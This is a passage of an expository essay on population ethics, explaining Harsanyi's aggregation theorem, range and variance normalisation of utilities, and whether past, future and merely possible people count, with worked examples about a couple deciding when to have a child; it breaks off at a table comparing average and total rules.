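# Weighing Past, Future and Merely Possible People in a Utilitarian Objective

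## The aggregate objective and the people it might count

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories that judge how good an outcome is by adding up some quantity across people. In its classical form the quantity is happiness. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) traces the doctrine to Leibniz and credits Bentham with making it widely known. Preference utilitarianism instead adds up the satisfaction of people's preferences. Both versions must specify which people to count. According to *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, utilitarians agree that a larger total is better when the set of people is fixed. Difficulties arise when an action can change who is in that set, as having a child does.

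The choice of whom to count has practical consequences. *How Important Is Population Ethics* (2014), from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, describes a donor choosing between deworming pills and work on climate change. The pills mostly help people alive now, while much of the benefit of a milder climate goes to people not yet conceived. Which use of the money is better depends partly on whether the sum includes only the billions of people who exist now or also the far greater number who might exist later.

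### Utility functions

A world-history, or history for short, is one complete way the world could go, from beginning to end. A utility function gives each history a number. It represents a person's preferences if the person always prefers the history with the higher number, and always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. (The expected utility of a lottery is the utility of each history it might lead to, multiplied by that history's probability and added up.)

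Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how to derive a person's utilities from their attitude to gambles. Suppose a couple, Mara and Tom, can try for a child now, wait two months and then try, or have no child. Mara likes waiting best and having no child least, so those histories get utilities of 1 and 0. The utility of trying now is set by the gamble between those two histories that she finds exactly as attractive as trying now. If that gamble is a 70% chance of the waiting history and a 30% chance of the childless one, trying now has a utility of 0.7.

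The method works for anyone whose preferences obey four axioms. The person can compare any two lotteries (completeness). Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C (transitivity). Mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others does not change which of them the person prefers (independence). And no history is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else (continuity).

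The choice of 0 and 1 as endpoints was arbitrary. If we replace Mara's function u with 2u+3, her three histories get utilities of 5, 4.4 and 3. The gamble she found as good as trying now has an expected utility of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3, which is again 4.4. Multiplying u by a positive number and adding a constant transforms every expected utility in the same way, so no comparison between lotteries changes and the new function expresses the same preferences. Squaring u also keeps the three histories in order, but it lowers the utility of trying now to 0.49 while the gamble's expected utility stays at 0.7. The squared function therefore describes someone more willing to take risks than Mara.

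A utility function has no natural unit or zero. If Mara's utility for some history is 0.7 and Tom's is 0.6, we can't tell from those numbers which of them cares more.

### From many utility functions to one

An aggregate objective is a single ranking of histories built from many people's utilities. The usual form is a weighted sum:

W(h) = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(h)

Here h is a history, uᵢ is person i's utility function, and wᵢ is person i's weight, the number that multiplies their utility in the sum. Doubling Tom's utility function and halving his weight leaves W unchanged. A weight therefore has no meaning without a common scale, which is a rule that fixes the unit of each person's utility function. Several rules are possible, and they can conflict.

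John Harsanyi's paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, first published in 1955, gives a reason to treat social welfare as a sum of individual utilities. Economists in the tradition of Vilfredo Pareto had discredited that view, which assumed that utilities could be measured and compared. The economist Abram Bergson had recommended replacing the sum with any mathematical function that suited one's own values. Harsanyi proved that the function must be a weighted sum of individual utilities (give or take a constant) if it meets two fairly modest requirements. First, everyone's preferences and the aggregate ranking must obey the axioms of expected utility. Second, the aggregate ranking must respect the Pareto principle: if everyone who counts prefers one option to another, it must rank that option higher, and if everyone is indifferent, it must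 rank the two equally.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof uses an example in which Ann and Bob each receive one piece of fruit. Both like bananas best (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. W(a, s) is the value of giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, scaled so that W(1, 1) = 1 and W(0, 0) = 0.

1. Suppose Bob gets a coconut whatever happens. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a chance a of a banana (otherwise a coconut), and Bob has no stake, so the aggregate must be indifferent too. Hence W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0).
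2. By the same reasoning, W(0, s) = s × W(0, 1).
3. Now compare two coin flips. In the first, heads gives both people the fruit they like, apple and strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each person has the same 50% chance of the same fruit in both flips, so both are indifferent, and so is the aggregate.
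4. The expected values must then match: half of W(a, s) equals half of W(a, 0) plus half of W(0, s). It follows that W(a, s) = a × W(1, 0) + s × W(0, 1), a weighted sum in which W(1, 0) is Ann's weight and W(0, 1) is Bob's.

Step 3 is also the step an egalitarian will want to reject. Ann and Bob always end up equally lucky under the first flip and never under the second, yet the Pareto principle requires the aggregate objective to rank the two flips equally.

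The theorem does not determine the weights, as d'Aspremont and Mongin explain in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. If the Pareto principle covers only cases of unanimous indifference, as in Harsanyi's original version, some weights can be zero or negative. A stronger version, on which an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody is always better, makes every weight positive. Even then, the weights may not be unique. If two people have identical utility functions, only the sum of their weights affects the ranking. Equal weights require a further assumption of anonymity, meaning that swapping which person has which utility level changes nothing. This assumption makes sense only if the levels are already on a common scale.

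The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem adds up the wrong thing, because its utilities encode attitudes to risk and need not be proportional to well-being. Suppose each person is cautious, and their utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with five units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5. If one has ten units and the other none, total utility is only about 3.2, although total well-being is the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept that Harsanyi needs the extra premise that utility rises linearly with well-being. The objection is weaker against preference utilitarians, because their theory aims to satisfy preferences, but they must still defend gambles as the right measure of how strong a preference is.

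Harsanyi's theorem takes the list of people as given. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which applies the theorem to the goals of a powerful AI, includes a note that it assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. The note was added after a commenter pointed out that an unstated assumption of this kind could leave the resulting policy open to manipulation by anyone able to create, destroy or modify people. Later theorems cover populations that change, but they need further assumptions about what adding a person does to the total.

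The zero of the utility scale also matters when the list of people varies from one history to another. With a fixed list, adding 3 to everyone's utility raises every history's total by the same amount and changes no ranking. If each history's sum covers only the people who live in it, the same change adds 3 for each of those people, so histories with more people gain on those with fewer.

### Who might be on the list

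Mara and Tom's decision alone involves every kind of person the objective might count. The table shows who exists at some time in each of the three histories open to them.

| Person | Try now | Wait two months | No child | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, Mara's grandmother, who died ten years ago | yes | yes | yes | past |
| Mara and Tom | yes | yes | yes | present |
| Leo, whom Tom's sister will have next year on another continent | yes | yes | yes | future whatever they do |
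| Clara, the child they would conceive now | yes | no | no | contingent |
| Dan, the child they would conceive in two months | no | yes | no | contingent |
| Eli, the child Mara would have had with a man she never met | no | no | no | merely possible |

Clara and Dan are different people because they would grow from different eggs and sperm. They are contingent, meaning that whether each exists depends on which option the couple choose. A merely possible person is someone who could have existed but never does. A contingent person can also be merely possible. If the couple wait, for example, Dan will exist and Clara will be merely possible, and trying now reverses this. Eli is merely possible whichever option they choose. Fewer people are in Leo's position than it seems, and fewer still the further ahead one looks, because small changes in who meets whom, and when, change which children people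 conceive.

Where one draws the line can decide real policies. Arrhenius (2003), in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, discusses Derek Parfit's case of a health service that can afford only one of two programmes. The first tests pregnant women for a condition that would handicap their child and treats it, sparing 1,000 children the handicap. The second tests women before they conceive and advises those with a different, temporary condition to wait two months. It also results in 1,000 fewer children with the handicap, but the healthy children are different people from those who would otherwise have been born. Parfit thought the programmes equally good. Someone who gives contingent people less weight will prefer the first, because it helps children who are already on the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity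 Problem* presents this as a general difficulty about what we owe to people not yet conceived.

*The Need for Merely Possible People* (Gustafsson, 2024) reports that the philosopher W. V. Quine thought only the interests of actual people matter, including those of future people who will in fact exist. On this view, whether Clara counts depends on what Mara and Tom end up doing.

### Two things a utility could measure

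We have so far called uᵢ "person i's utility" without saying what it measures. Harsanyi wrote about preferences, while Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow the philosopher John Broome in restating the theorem in terms of what is good for each person. The proof works the same way on both readings when the list of people is fixed and all of them exist, but the readings differ for people who might not exist.

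On the welfare reading, uᵢ(h) is how well person i's life goes in h. A life that does not take place does not go well or badly. Rabinowicz and Arrhenius (2010), in *Better to Be Than Not to Be?*, call it nonsensical to ascribe welfare to a person in a state where they do not exist. Melinda Roberts disagrees and assigns the non-existent a welfare of zero. The dispute makes no difference for Eli, who has either no welfare in any of the three histories or zero welfare in all of them, and so does not affect how they compare.

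On the welfare reading, the only possible people who can affect a choice are those who would exist under at least one of the options. Caring about possible people is therefore not hopeless, as is commonly feared, just because there are infinitely many of them. It also doesn't matter that Clara currently has no tastes or level of happiness, because her parents can still estimate what her life would be like if she existed, much as they estimate what their own old age will be like.

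Clara's case is harder because she exists in only one of the histories. Broome argued that living can never be better for a person than never having lived. If it were, never having lived would have been worse for her, but then she would not have existed for anything to be worse for her. Rabinowicz and Arrhenius reject the inference from "living is better for her" to "never having lived would have been worse for her". "Better for" relates a person to two states of affairs, and it can hold as long as the person exists. If Clara is born and has a good life, existing is better for her than not existing, but we cannot say that never being born would have been worse for her. They suggest asking what a guardian angel who cares only about Clara's interests would choose for her.

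Anyone who agrees with Broome and also holds that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone has to ignore everyone who exists in just one of the outcomes. Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, tests this position on a choice between two futures. In one, everyone born from now on has an excellent life. In the other, the same number of people are born, but they are all different people and their lives are hellish. People alive today fare the same in both. The position cannot rank the first future above the second, which is very hard to accept.

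On the preference reading, uᵢ is a ranking of whole histories, and the definition of a ranking doesn't require its owner to exist in the histories ranked. Ruth could have cared about what would happen to her orchard after her death. Mara can prefer a history without a nuclear war to one with it, even if she is never born in either. Broome likewise says that a person may prefer one history to another without existing in both. Rabinowicz and Arrhenius, who quote him on this, doubt that such a preference settles what is better *for* the person. They seem right, since Mara's wish for a peaceful world without her is hardly about her own good. But a preference utilitarian who sets out to satisfy preferences, whatever they are about, has no obvious reason to exclude hers.

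Suppose that Clara would become a composer and that Eli, had he lived, would have wanted more music in the world. His utility function gives 0.9 to trying now and 0.2 to waiting. Suppose also that everyone else's weighted utilities add up to 9.5 if the couple try now and 10 if they wait, so without Eli they should wait. Including him with a weight of 1 changes the totals to 10.4 and 10.2, so the couple should try now, even though he exists in none of the available histories.

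A preference utilitarian can refuse to count Eli. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) assumes that a world's value depends only on the preferences it contains and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. None of the three histories contains Eli's preferences, so on this view they don't count. The disagreement is over whether a preference matters only if somebody actually has it, or whether a merely possible person's ranking of the histories is enough.

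If the ranking is enough, it is hard to stop at Eli. He might have grown up tone-deaf and wanted silence, so a single possible person has many possible utility functions, and it is simpler to count the functions directly than to count people. In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, Wei Dai (2010) reached this point from a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson that morality should take account of everyone's preferences, including those of people who could exist but don't. Dai asked whether a utilitarian AI should sum over every logically possible utility function with equal weights and, if not, what weights it should use.

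## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

Weights have no meaning without a common scale, so Dai's question about equal weights does not yet have a definite answer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Ann cares only about the first, so her utilities are (1, 0, 0, 0). Ben wants the second or the third and doesn't mind which, so his are (0, 1, 1, 0). If both have a weight of 1, outcomes 1, 2 and 3 tie with a total of 1 each. But (0, 2, 2, 0) expresses Ben's preferences equally well, and using those numbers with the same weights makes outcomes 2 and 3 win. Doubling Ann's numbers instead makes outcome 1 win.

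A normalisation rule removes this freedom by picking out one of the many utility functions that express a person's preferences. Range normalisation gives each person's worst outcome 0 and their best outcome 1:

u*(x) = (u(x) − worst) / (best − worst)

Variance normalisation gives everyone's utilities a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

u*(x) = (u(x) − mean) / (standard deviation)

The variance is the average squared distance of the utilities from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Neither can be used to rescale the utilities of someone who is indifferent among all the outcomes, because that would mean dividing by zero, but such a person doesn't affect the ranking anyway.

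Ann's utilities have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. For Ben both figures are 0.5.

| Outcome | Ann, range | Ben, range | Total | Ann, variance | Ben, variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.73 | −1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −1.58 |

Range normalisation leaves the tie in place. Variance normalisation favours outcome 1 because Ann's utilities are less spread out than Ben's, so the rule stretches them more. The amount each formula subtracts doesn't matter here, but it does when different outcomes contain different people.

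### Arguments for range normalisation

Range normalisation dates back to at least 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow credited it to Abraham Kaplan (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021, *Fair Utilitarianism*). Isbell defended it in 1959 on grounds of fairness. Defenders of this kind hold that society should treat one person's best outcome as equivalent to another's, even if the two people don't enjoy them equally. Critics doubt that this is fair. If only a dollar is at stake, for example, range normalisation gives a rich person's wish for it the same weight as a poor person's.

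Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add one axiom to Harsanyi's theorem to settle the weights it left open. They measure the strength of a person's preference between two options by the difference on that person's 0–1 scale. Their axiom says that if two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two options, and everyone else is indifferent, the aggregate must be indifferent too. One person's weighted gain must then cancel the other's weighted loss, and because the gain and loss are the same size, the weights must be equal. The proof is short because the axiom already uses the 0–1 scale to decide which preferences are equally strong. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this is an ethical judgement, which treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being even if they don't.

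A different argument starts from Arrow's proof that no method of combining individual rankings into a social one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that society's ranking of the available options must not depend on what people think of unavailable ones. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) opens with a quotation saying that comparisons of strength of preference must violate this condition if they rest on preferences alone, since they have to consider how each person ranks the two options against others. Dhillon and Mertens weakened Arrow's conditions, chiefly by letting the social ranking respond to how strongly people prefer things. They proved that the only rule meeting the weakened conditions is to normalise the range of each person's utilities and add up the results. Economists call this rule relative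 utilitarianism.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman went further in 1995 and argued that the rule is the only correct way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied. If satisfaction means only how far the world matches a person's preferences, two people must be equally satisfied when each has their best possible outcome, or when each has their worst. Sevilla (2009) explains in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence between mind and brain* that ranking one of them above the other would require information about something besides their choices, such as how they feel.

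Hausman thought the rule unfair, and concluded that well-being cannot consist in the satisfaction of preferences, because an account of well-being has to permit ethically acceptable comparisons. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that his arguments for the rule's uniqueness fail, and that his demand for acceptable comparisons would also undermine other plausible accounts of the good. Sevilla also rejects the rule. Suppose John is depressed even in his best possible circumstances, while someone else is happy in theirs. Range normalisation counts them as equally well off. A preference utilitarian can accept that result only by giving up the claim that the sum measures how well people's lives go.

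### Arguments for variance normalisation

Other rules seem just as fair. Amartya Sen pointed out that one could set each person's worst outcome to 0 and make their utilities over all outcomes add up to 1. Ben's utilities would then be (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) and outcome 1 would win. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject Sen's rule in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* because it treats opposite preferences differently. Someone who hates outcome 1 and likes the other three equally has the reverse of Ann's preferences, but the rule gives them a stake one third the size of hers.

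They also reject range normalisation and argue for equal variance. They mainly study how to act when unsure which moral theory is true, so they discuss theories instead of people and degrees of belief instead of weights, but they think the arguments are also relevant to people. They want a rule that gives everyone "equal say", meaning that those with equal weight have equal influence over decisions.

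One argument against range normalisation concerns Sophie, who has 99% confidence in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the first, so she must not lie, even if her confidence in the second theory is far below 1%. The method gives this much weight to a theory that classes every option as either fine or terrible because ordinary decisions can span its whole scale, while they span almost none of the scale of a theory with a few extreme outcomes at each end.

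Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two arguments for variance normalisation, one of which is geometrical. With two outcomes, we can plot any utility function as a point on a plane, using one axis for each outcome. Functions that rate both outcomes equally lie on a diagonal line and have no influence on the decision. A function's distance from that line is then a measure of its influence. With any finite number of outcomes, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence requires equal variance. But the argument depends on measuring distance in the ordinary way. If distance means the largest difference along any single axis, equal influence requires equal range instead, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that ordinary distance is not obviously the right choice.

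Their other argument borrows from the theory of voting. Suppose we give someone a tiny amount of extra weight without knowing anything about other people's preferences. The chance that this tips the decision from B to A is proportional to how much the person prefers A to B. If it does, the person gains that same amount. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the square of the difference, and the average squared difference between pairs of outcomes is twice the variance. Extra weight is worth the same to everyone only if their variances are equal. Someone who thinks equal say is just about the chance of tipping the decision would leave out the squaring and equalise the average difference.

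Giving everyone's utilities equal variance can still look unfair. With a thousand equally weighted outcomes, someone who wants exactly one and is indifferent among the rest gains about 32 on their normalised scale from getting it. Someone who likes half the outcomes and dislikes the other half gains 2 from getting a good one instead of a bad one. The first person's preference therefore outweighs those of fifteen people like the second.

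### Which outcomes fix the scale

We can now add a fifth outcome to Ann and Ben's four, one that is worth 10 to Ben and nothing to Ann and that nobody can bring about. Ben's utilities become (0, 1, 1, 0, 10), which range normalisation turns into (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 1). His stake in outcome 2 falls from 1 to 0.1 while Ann's stake in outcome 1 stays at 1, so the tie is broken clearly in Ann's favour. Variance normalisation has a similar effect. The difference between outcomes 1 and 2 falls from 2 to about 0.26 for Ben and rises from 2.3 to 2.5 for Ann.

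Neither person's attitude to the four available outcomes has changed, and both still have a weight of 1. But the choice of outcomes used to fix the scale also partly determines how much each person's preferences count. Hausman, whose scale covered everything a person has conceived of, conceded that people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off.

The obvious remedy is to set the scale using only the available options. Ben then gets his stake back, and the ranking respects independence of irrelevant alternatives. But this can hide how much is at stake for each person. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) uses an example from the economist David Pearce. One of five children in a kindergarten has a fatal illness. Option x gives the four healthy children 1,001 toys each and lets the fifth die. Option y gives them 1,000 toys each and cures the fifth.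 If these two options fix the scale, x beats y by four to one. If the scale also includes outcomes in which each healthy child would die, one extra toy might be worth only 0.001 to each of them, and y wins by 4.996 to 4.

Scaling each person's utilities to the available options can also produce cyclic choices. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this for moral theories, and the example also works with ten people. Four rank the options C, B, A from best to worst, three rank them A, C, B, and three rank them B, A, C. When only two options are available, the gap between a person's preferred option and the other is the same for everyone, so adding up the scores is equivalent to counting votes. B beats A by seven to three, C beats B by seven to three, and A beats C by six to four. A planner who makes these choices one after another can therefore return to the option they started with.

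Using every conceivable outcome avoids the cycle, because the scale no longer changes from one decision to the next. But Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that if people always want more income and there is no upper limit to it, nobody has a best outcome to set at 1. The same is true of anyone who thinks each extra happy century makes a history better by a fixed amount. It is also much harder to place an option among all conceivable outcomes than among the three under consideration.

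A further problem with variance normalisation is that the result depends on how much each outcome counts in the average. Suppose we split Ann's outcome 1 into two versions that she likes equally, one in which it rains the next day and one in which it doesn't. There are now five outcomes, two that she wants and two that Ben wants, so their utilities have the same variance and the original tie returns, even though only the description has changed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose weighting the options by the decision-maker's prior, meaning the probabilities the decision-maker would assign before having any evidence. If the weights were current probabilities, the scale would shift whenever the decision-maker learned something. The decision-maker could then choose an option while knowing that, once it was chosen, the new scale would favour a different one. Even with this proposal, decision-makers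 with different priors will use different scales.

Peitler and Schlag prove that no rule can satisfy five conditions at once. Three are familiar from Harsanyi's theorem, namely the axioms of expected utility, the stronger Pareto principle and anonymity. The other two are independence of irrelevant alternatives and menu independence, which means that removing an option from the menu does not change how the others rank. Peitler and Schlag therefore weaken either of the last two, using the idea of a comparable option. An option is comparable to a set of others if each person likes it exactly as much as some lottery over that set. Such an option does not extend anyone's range. Ben's fifth outcome isn't comparable to the first four, since no lottery over them is worth 10 to him, but an outcome worth 0.5 to him and 0 to Ann would be.

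If we keep independence of irrelevant alternatives and require menu independence only when the removed options are comparable to those that stay, the only rule left sets each person's worst available option at 0 and best at 1, then adds up everyone's utilities. If we instead keep menu independence and let preferences about unavailable options matter only when those options are not comparable, the only rule left is Dhillon and Mertens's, which sets 0 and 1 at each person's worst and best among all possible outcomes. Both results assume at least 2n + 4 possible outcomes, where n is the number of people.

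Variance normalisation fails both of the weakened conditions, because even a comparable option changes the variance. For example, adding an outcome worth 0.5 to Ben and 0 to Ann changes the ratio of their stakes from about 1.15 to about 1.12. The theorems therefore support range over variance normalisation, at least for anyone who thinks that options in the middle of everybody's range should make no difference.

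The theorems don't determine which of the two scales to use. Peitler and Schlag suggest basing the scale on the available options in bargaining, where a fair compromise depends on what the parties can achieve, and on all possible outcomes in public policy, where governments take many decisions in sequence and should be consistent. They advise against using any set in between, because a planner who can tailor the set to each decision can justify almost any choice.

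Others propose something in between. Matthew Adler sets the worst outcome at 0 and life at the poverty line at 1, so that the scale doesn't depend on anyone's best possible outcome. Fleurbaey and Zuber propose scaling utilities so that a little extra consumption at the poverty line is worth the same to everyone. That works even if there is no best outcome and, if people dislike risk, it gives everyone below the line priority over everyone above it. Both proposals need a benchmark that means roughly the same thing in everyone's life. A poverty line can do that for consumption, but it is hard to think of a counterpart for whole world-histories.

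### Lying, and preferences nobody can observe

A normalisation rule also gives people reasons to misstate their preferences. Suppose Mara and Tom are choosing where to live. On a 0–1 scale, Mara's utilities are 1 for the coast, 0.8 for the city, and 0 for both Tom's home village and staying put. Tom's are 0.2 for the coast, 0.5 for the city, 1 for the village and 0 for staying put. The city has the highest total, 1.3, and the coast is second with 1.2. If Mara claims to dislike the city as much as the village, the city's total drops to 0.5 and she gets the coast. If she couldn't lie but could train herself to hate the city, she would get the same result.

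Variance normalisation discourages some exaggeration, because if a person rates half of all outcomes as wonderful and the other half as terrible, their utilities have a large variance and the rule scales them down. It doesn't stop Mara, whose lie still gets her the coast. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by Stuart Armstrong, notes that no normalisation is immune to lying if it respects the Pareto principle and doesn't let one person dictate the result.

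When the scale depends on every conceivable outcome, Ben has a different reason to lie. If he denies that he ever dreamed of the fifth outcome, his preferences among the other four count ten times as much. They would also count ten times as much if he really lost interest in the fifth.

Lying may do limited damage in some settings. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel studies people who divide a stock of goods by range normalisation and can report any increasing utility function that shows no taste for risk. When nobody would gain by changing their own report, the resulting division is sometimes one that a market would produce if everyone started with the same income, and under certain conditions it always is. That is a reasonable way to share goods, but reaching it this way requires people who are present and can respond to each other's reports.

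Some preferences can't be inferred from choices, even for living people. Peitler and Schlag treat a person at different ages as several people with conflicting interests, and add up their normalised utilities. Nobody can change their own past, so we can't tell from anyone's choices how much a sixty-year-old cares about having eaten well at thirty. Peitler and Schlag assume that the sixty-year-old doesn't care at all. This implies that consumption should rise with age, because people look forward to later pleasures but get nothing from earlier ones. Peitler and Schlag leave open whether the assumption is plausible.

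The utilities of the dead are harder to put on a common scale. Mara's grandmother Ruth may have told her family that she wanted her orchard kept. Turning that wish into a number would require her answers to questions about gambles, which nobody asked her. Relatives who speak for her could still exaggerate how much she wanted it.

There is no evidence of what Eli, the child Mara never had, would prefer. Whoever describes his preferences also decides how extreme they are, and so how large his stake is in any particular choice. Someone who wants more concert halls could describe an Eli who cares about nothing else. Counting utility functions instead of people would remove this guesswork, since each function is fully specified by its definition, but giving them all equal weight could leave every outcome tied. We would still have to choose the set of outcomes that fixes the scale.

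## Counting everyone who exists in the outcome

One answer to the question of whom to count is everybody who ever lives in the history we are evaluating. The outcome-population rule adds up their utilities with equal weight:

U(h) = Σ uᵢ(h), over everyone who exists at some time in h

Counting everyone who exists in the outcome is total utilitarianism, applied to utilities that are already on a common scale. Utilitarians usually rank complete histories because present choices affect how many people will live later and who they will be, as *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* explains (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999).

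Suppose Ruth, Mara, Tom and Leo have a combined utility of 24 if the couple try for a child now, 25 if they wait and 26 if they stay childless. Clara, who would exist only if they try now, would have a utility of 6, and Dan, who would exist only if they wait, would have a utility of 8. The totals are 30 for trying now, 33 for waiting and 26 for staying childless, so the couple should wait. Eli's utility isn't included in any total because Eli doesn't exist in any of these outcomes. Ruth and Leo count as much as Mara and Tom, although Ruth is dead and Leo is not yet born.

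Including Ruth rarely affects a choice on the welfare reading, because her life went equally well in every history still open to the couple. Including her can affect a choice on the preference reading, because if she wanted great-grandchildren, her utility is higher in the two histories that contain a child.

In Arrhenius's choice between an excellent and a hellish future, the rule favours the excellent one because it has the higher total, even though nobody who lives in both futures is better off in it. The rule also supports Parfit's view that the two health programmes are equally good. The list of people counted depends on the history, not on the date of the decision, so it stays the same when somebody dies or is born while a plan is under way.

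### The zero point

Ten people at a utility of 5 have a total of 50, and twenty people at 2 have a total of 40, so the smaller population is better. If we add 3 to everyone's utility, the totals become 80 and 100, and the larger population is better. With a fixed population, the same change would not change any ranking.

Both sets of numbers express the same preferences, so we can't use people's attitudes to gambles to determine which of the two populations is better until we decide where to put the zero. The normalisation rules don't put it in a sensible place. Range normalisation puts each person's zero at their worst outcome. If that outcome is a life of torture, creating someone to live it leaves the total unchanged, and creating someone to live a slightly less terrible life raises it. Variance normalisation puts the zero at a person's average over all outcomes. A person whose life would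 be splendid in every outcome then has negative utility in the outcomes where it is below their average, so creating them there lowers the total.

Utility is usually set to zero at a neutral life. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, in *The structure of critical sets*, define this as a life that is neither better nor worse, for the person living it, than a life without any experiences. Blackorby and colleagues add a test: a rational, self-interested and fully informed person whose life is below neutral would prefer to have had none of their experiences. They also suggest giving an excellent life a utility of 1. These two benchmarks fix the zero and the unit of everyone's utility function, so range or variance normalisation is unnecessary. But they help only if an excellent life is worth the same to everyone who has one, which is the kind of assumption that critics of range normalisation reject.

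A zero is harder to find on the preference reading, because preference utilitarians also count people's unselfish preferences. Mara assigns no single utility to not existing that could serve as her zero, because she wishes for peace and so ranks some histories without her above others. Preference utilitarians could instead take her utility in each history and subtract the utility she assigns to an otherwise identical history in which she never lives. Both histories would be equally peaceful, so her wish for peace would largely cancel out and hardly count, even though she is alive and has the wish.

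### Total, average and critical-level rules

The total rule has two main rivals. All three agree when the number of people is fixed.

- Total: Σ uᵢ
- Average: (1/n) Σ uᵢ
- Critical-level: Σ (uᵢ − c)

Here n is the number of people who ever exist, and c is the critical level, the utility a new person must exceed for adding them to improve the outcome. The total rule is the special case in which c = 0. *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) quotes Henry Sidgwick's classic statement of this rule, that population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible, and not stop where the average is highest.

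The table compares four populations, with neutral lives at 0 and a critical level of 1.

| Population | Total | Average | Critical-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 5 | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| 20 people at 2 | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| 1,000 people at 0.15 | 150 | 0.15 | −850 |
| 100 people at 1.5 | 150 | 1.5 | 50 |

On the total rule, an outcome with a thousand people whose lives are barely worth living can be better than one with ten people whose lives are good. However good the ten lives are, and however close to neutral the poorer lives are, a large enough number of the poorer lives would have a higher total. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. A separate problem is that the total also rises when someone creates people who are easy to satisfy.

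The conclusion is hard to escape because it follows from principles that look harmless. Adding 990 people at 0.1 to the ten people at 5, without affecting anyone else, seems to make things no worse, since the added lives are worth living. Changing the distribution so that all thousand people have 0.15 then looks like an improvement, since the total rises from 149 to 150 and the inequality disappears. If both steps are acceptable, the outcome with a thousand people at 0.15 is better than the one with the original ten.

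Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics: A Position-Based Axiomatic Approach*, list the main reactions to the Repugnant Conclusion. Michael Huemer, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Johan Gustafsson deny that it is repugnant. Larry Temkin thinks it reveals a basic flaw in adding up welfare. Temkin and others have also suggested giving up transitivity, so that each step could be an improvement without the last world being better than the first. Rusonik and Gilboa consider this a serious drawback, and it would be especially serious here, because a planner cannot maximise an objective that ranks worlds in a cycle.

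#### The average rule

The average rule avoids the repugnant conclusion. It also works without a defined zero point for utility, because adding 3 to everyone's utility raises every average by 3 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Blackorby and colleagues report that, given some other axioms, it is the only rule whose ranking stays the same whenever we shift or stretch everyone's utilities together.

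The weakness of averaging welfare is that the value of adding a person depends on people whom the addition doesn't affect. Adding someone with welfare 4 lowers the average of a population at 5 and raises the average of a population at 3. If everyone alive is at −5, adding a person at −4 raises the average, so creating someone whose life is worse than nothing counts as an improvement.

The unaffected people include the dead. Suppose a hundred people lived in the past with an average utility of 2, and ten people are alive now at 5. Adding a child at 4 raises the average over everyone who ever lives from 2.27 to 2.29. If the hundred had instead lived at 5, the same child would lower the average. Whether having a child improves the outcome would therefore depend on how well people lived in the distant past. Chichilnisky and colleagues argue that leaving out the dead doesn't help, because the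 ranking would then change as people died and a planner would abandon earlier plans.

A defender of the average rule might dismiss the case of people at −5 and −4 because the rule doesn't need a zero, and so doesn't need the idea of a life worse than nothing. *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) gives an example that doesn't depend on a zero. Ann exists only if a coin lands heads, and her utility is then 1 whatever we do. Bob exists either way. Policy f gives him 1 on heads and 7 on tails, and policy g gives him 9 on heads and 1 on tails.

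| | Ann, heads | Bob, heads | Ann, tails | Bob, tails | Expected average | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 1 | does not exist | 7 | 4 | 4.5 |
| g | 1 | 9 | does not exist | 1 | 3 | 5.5 |

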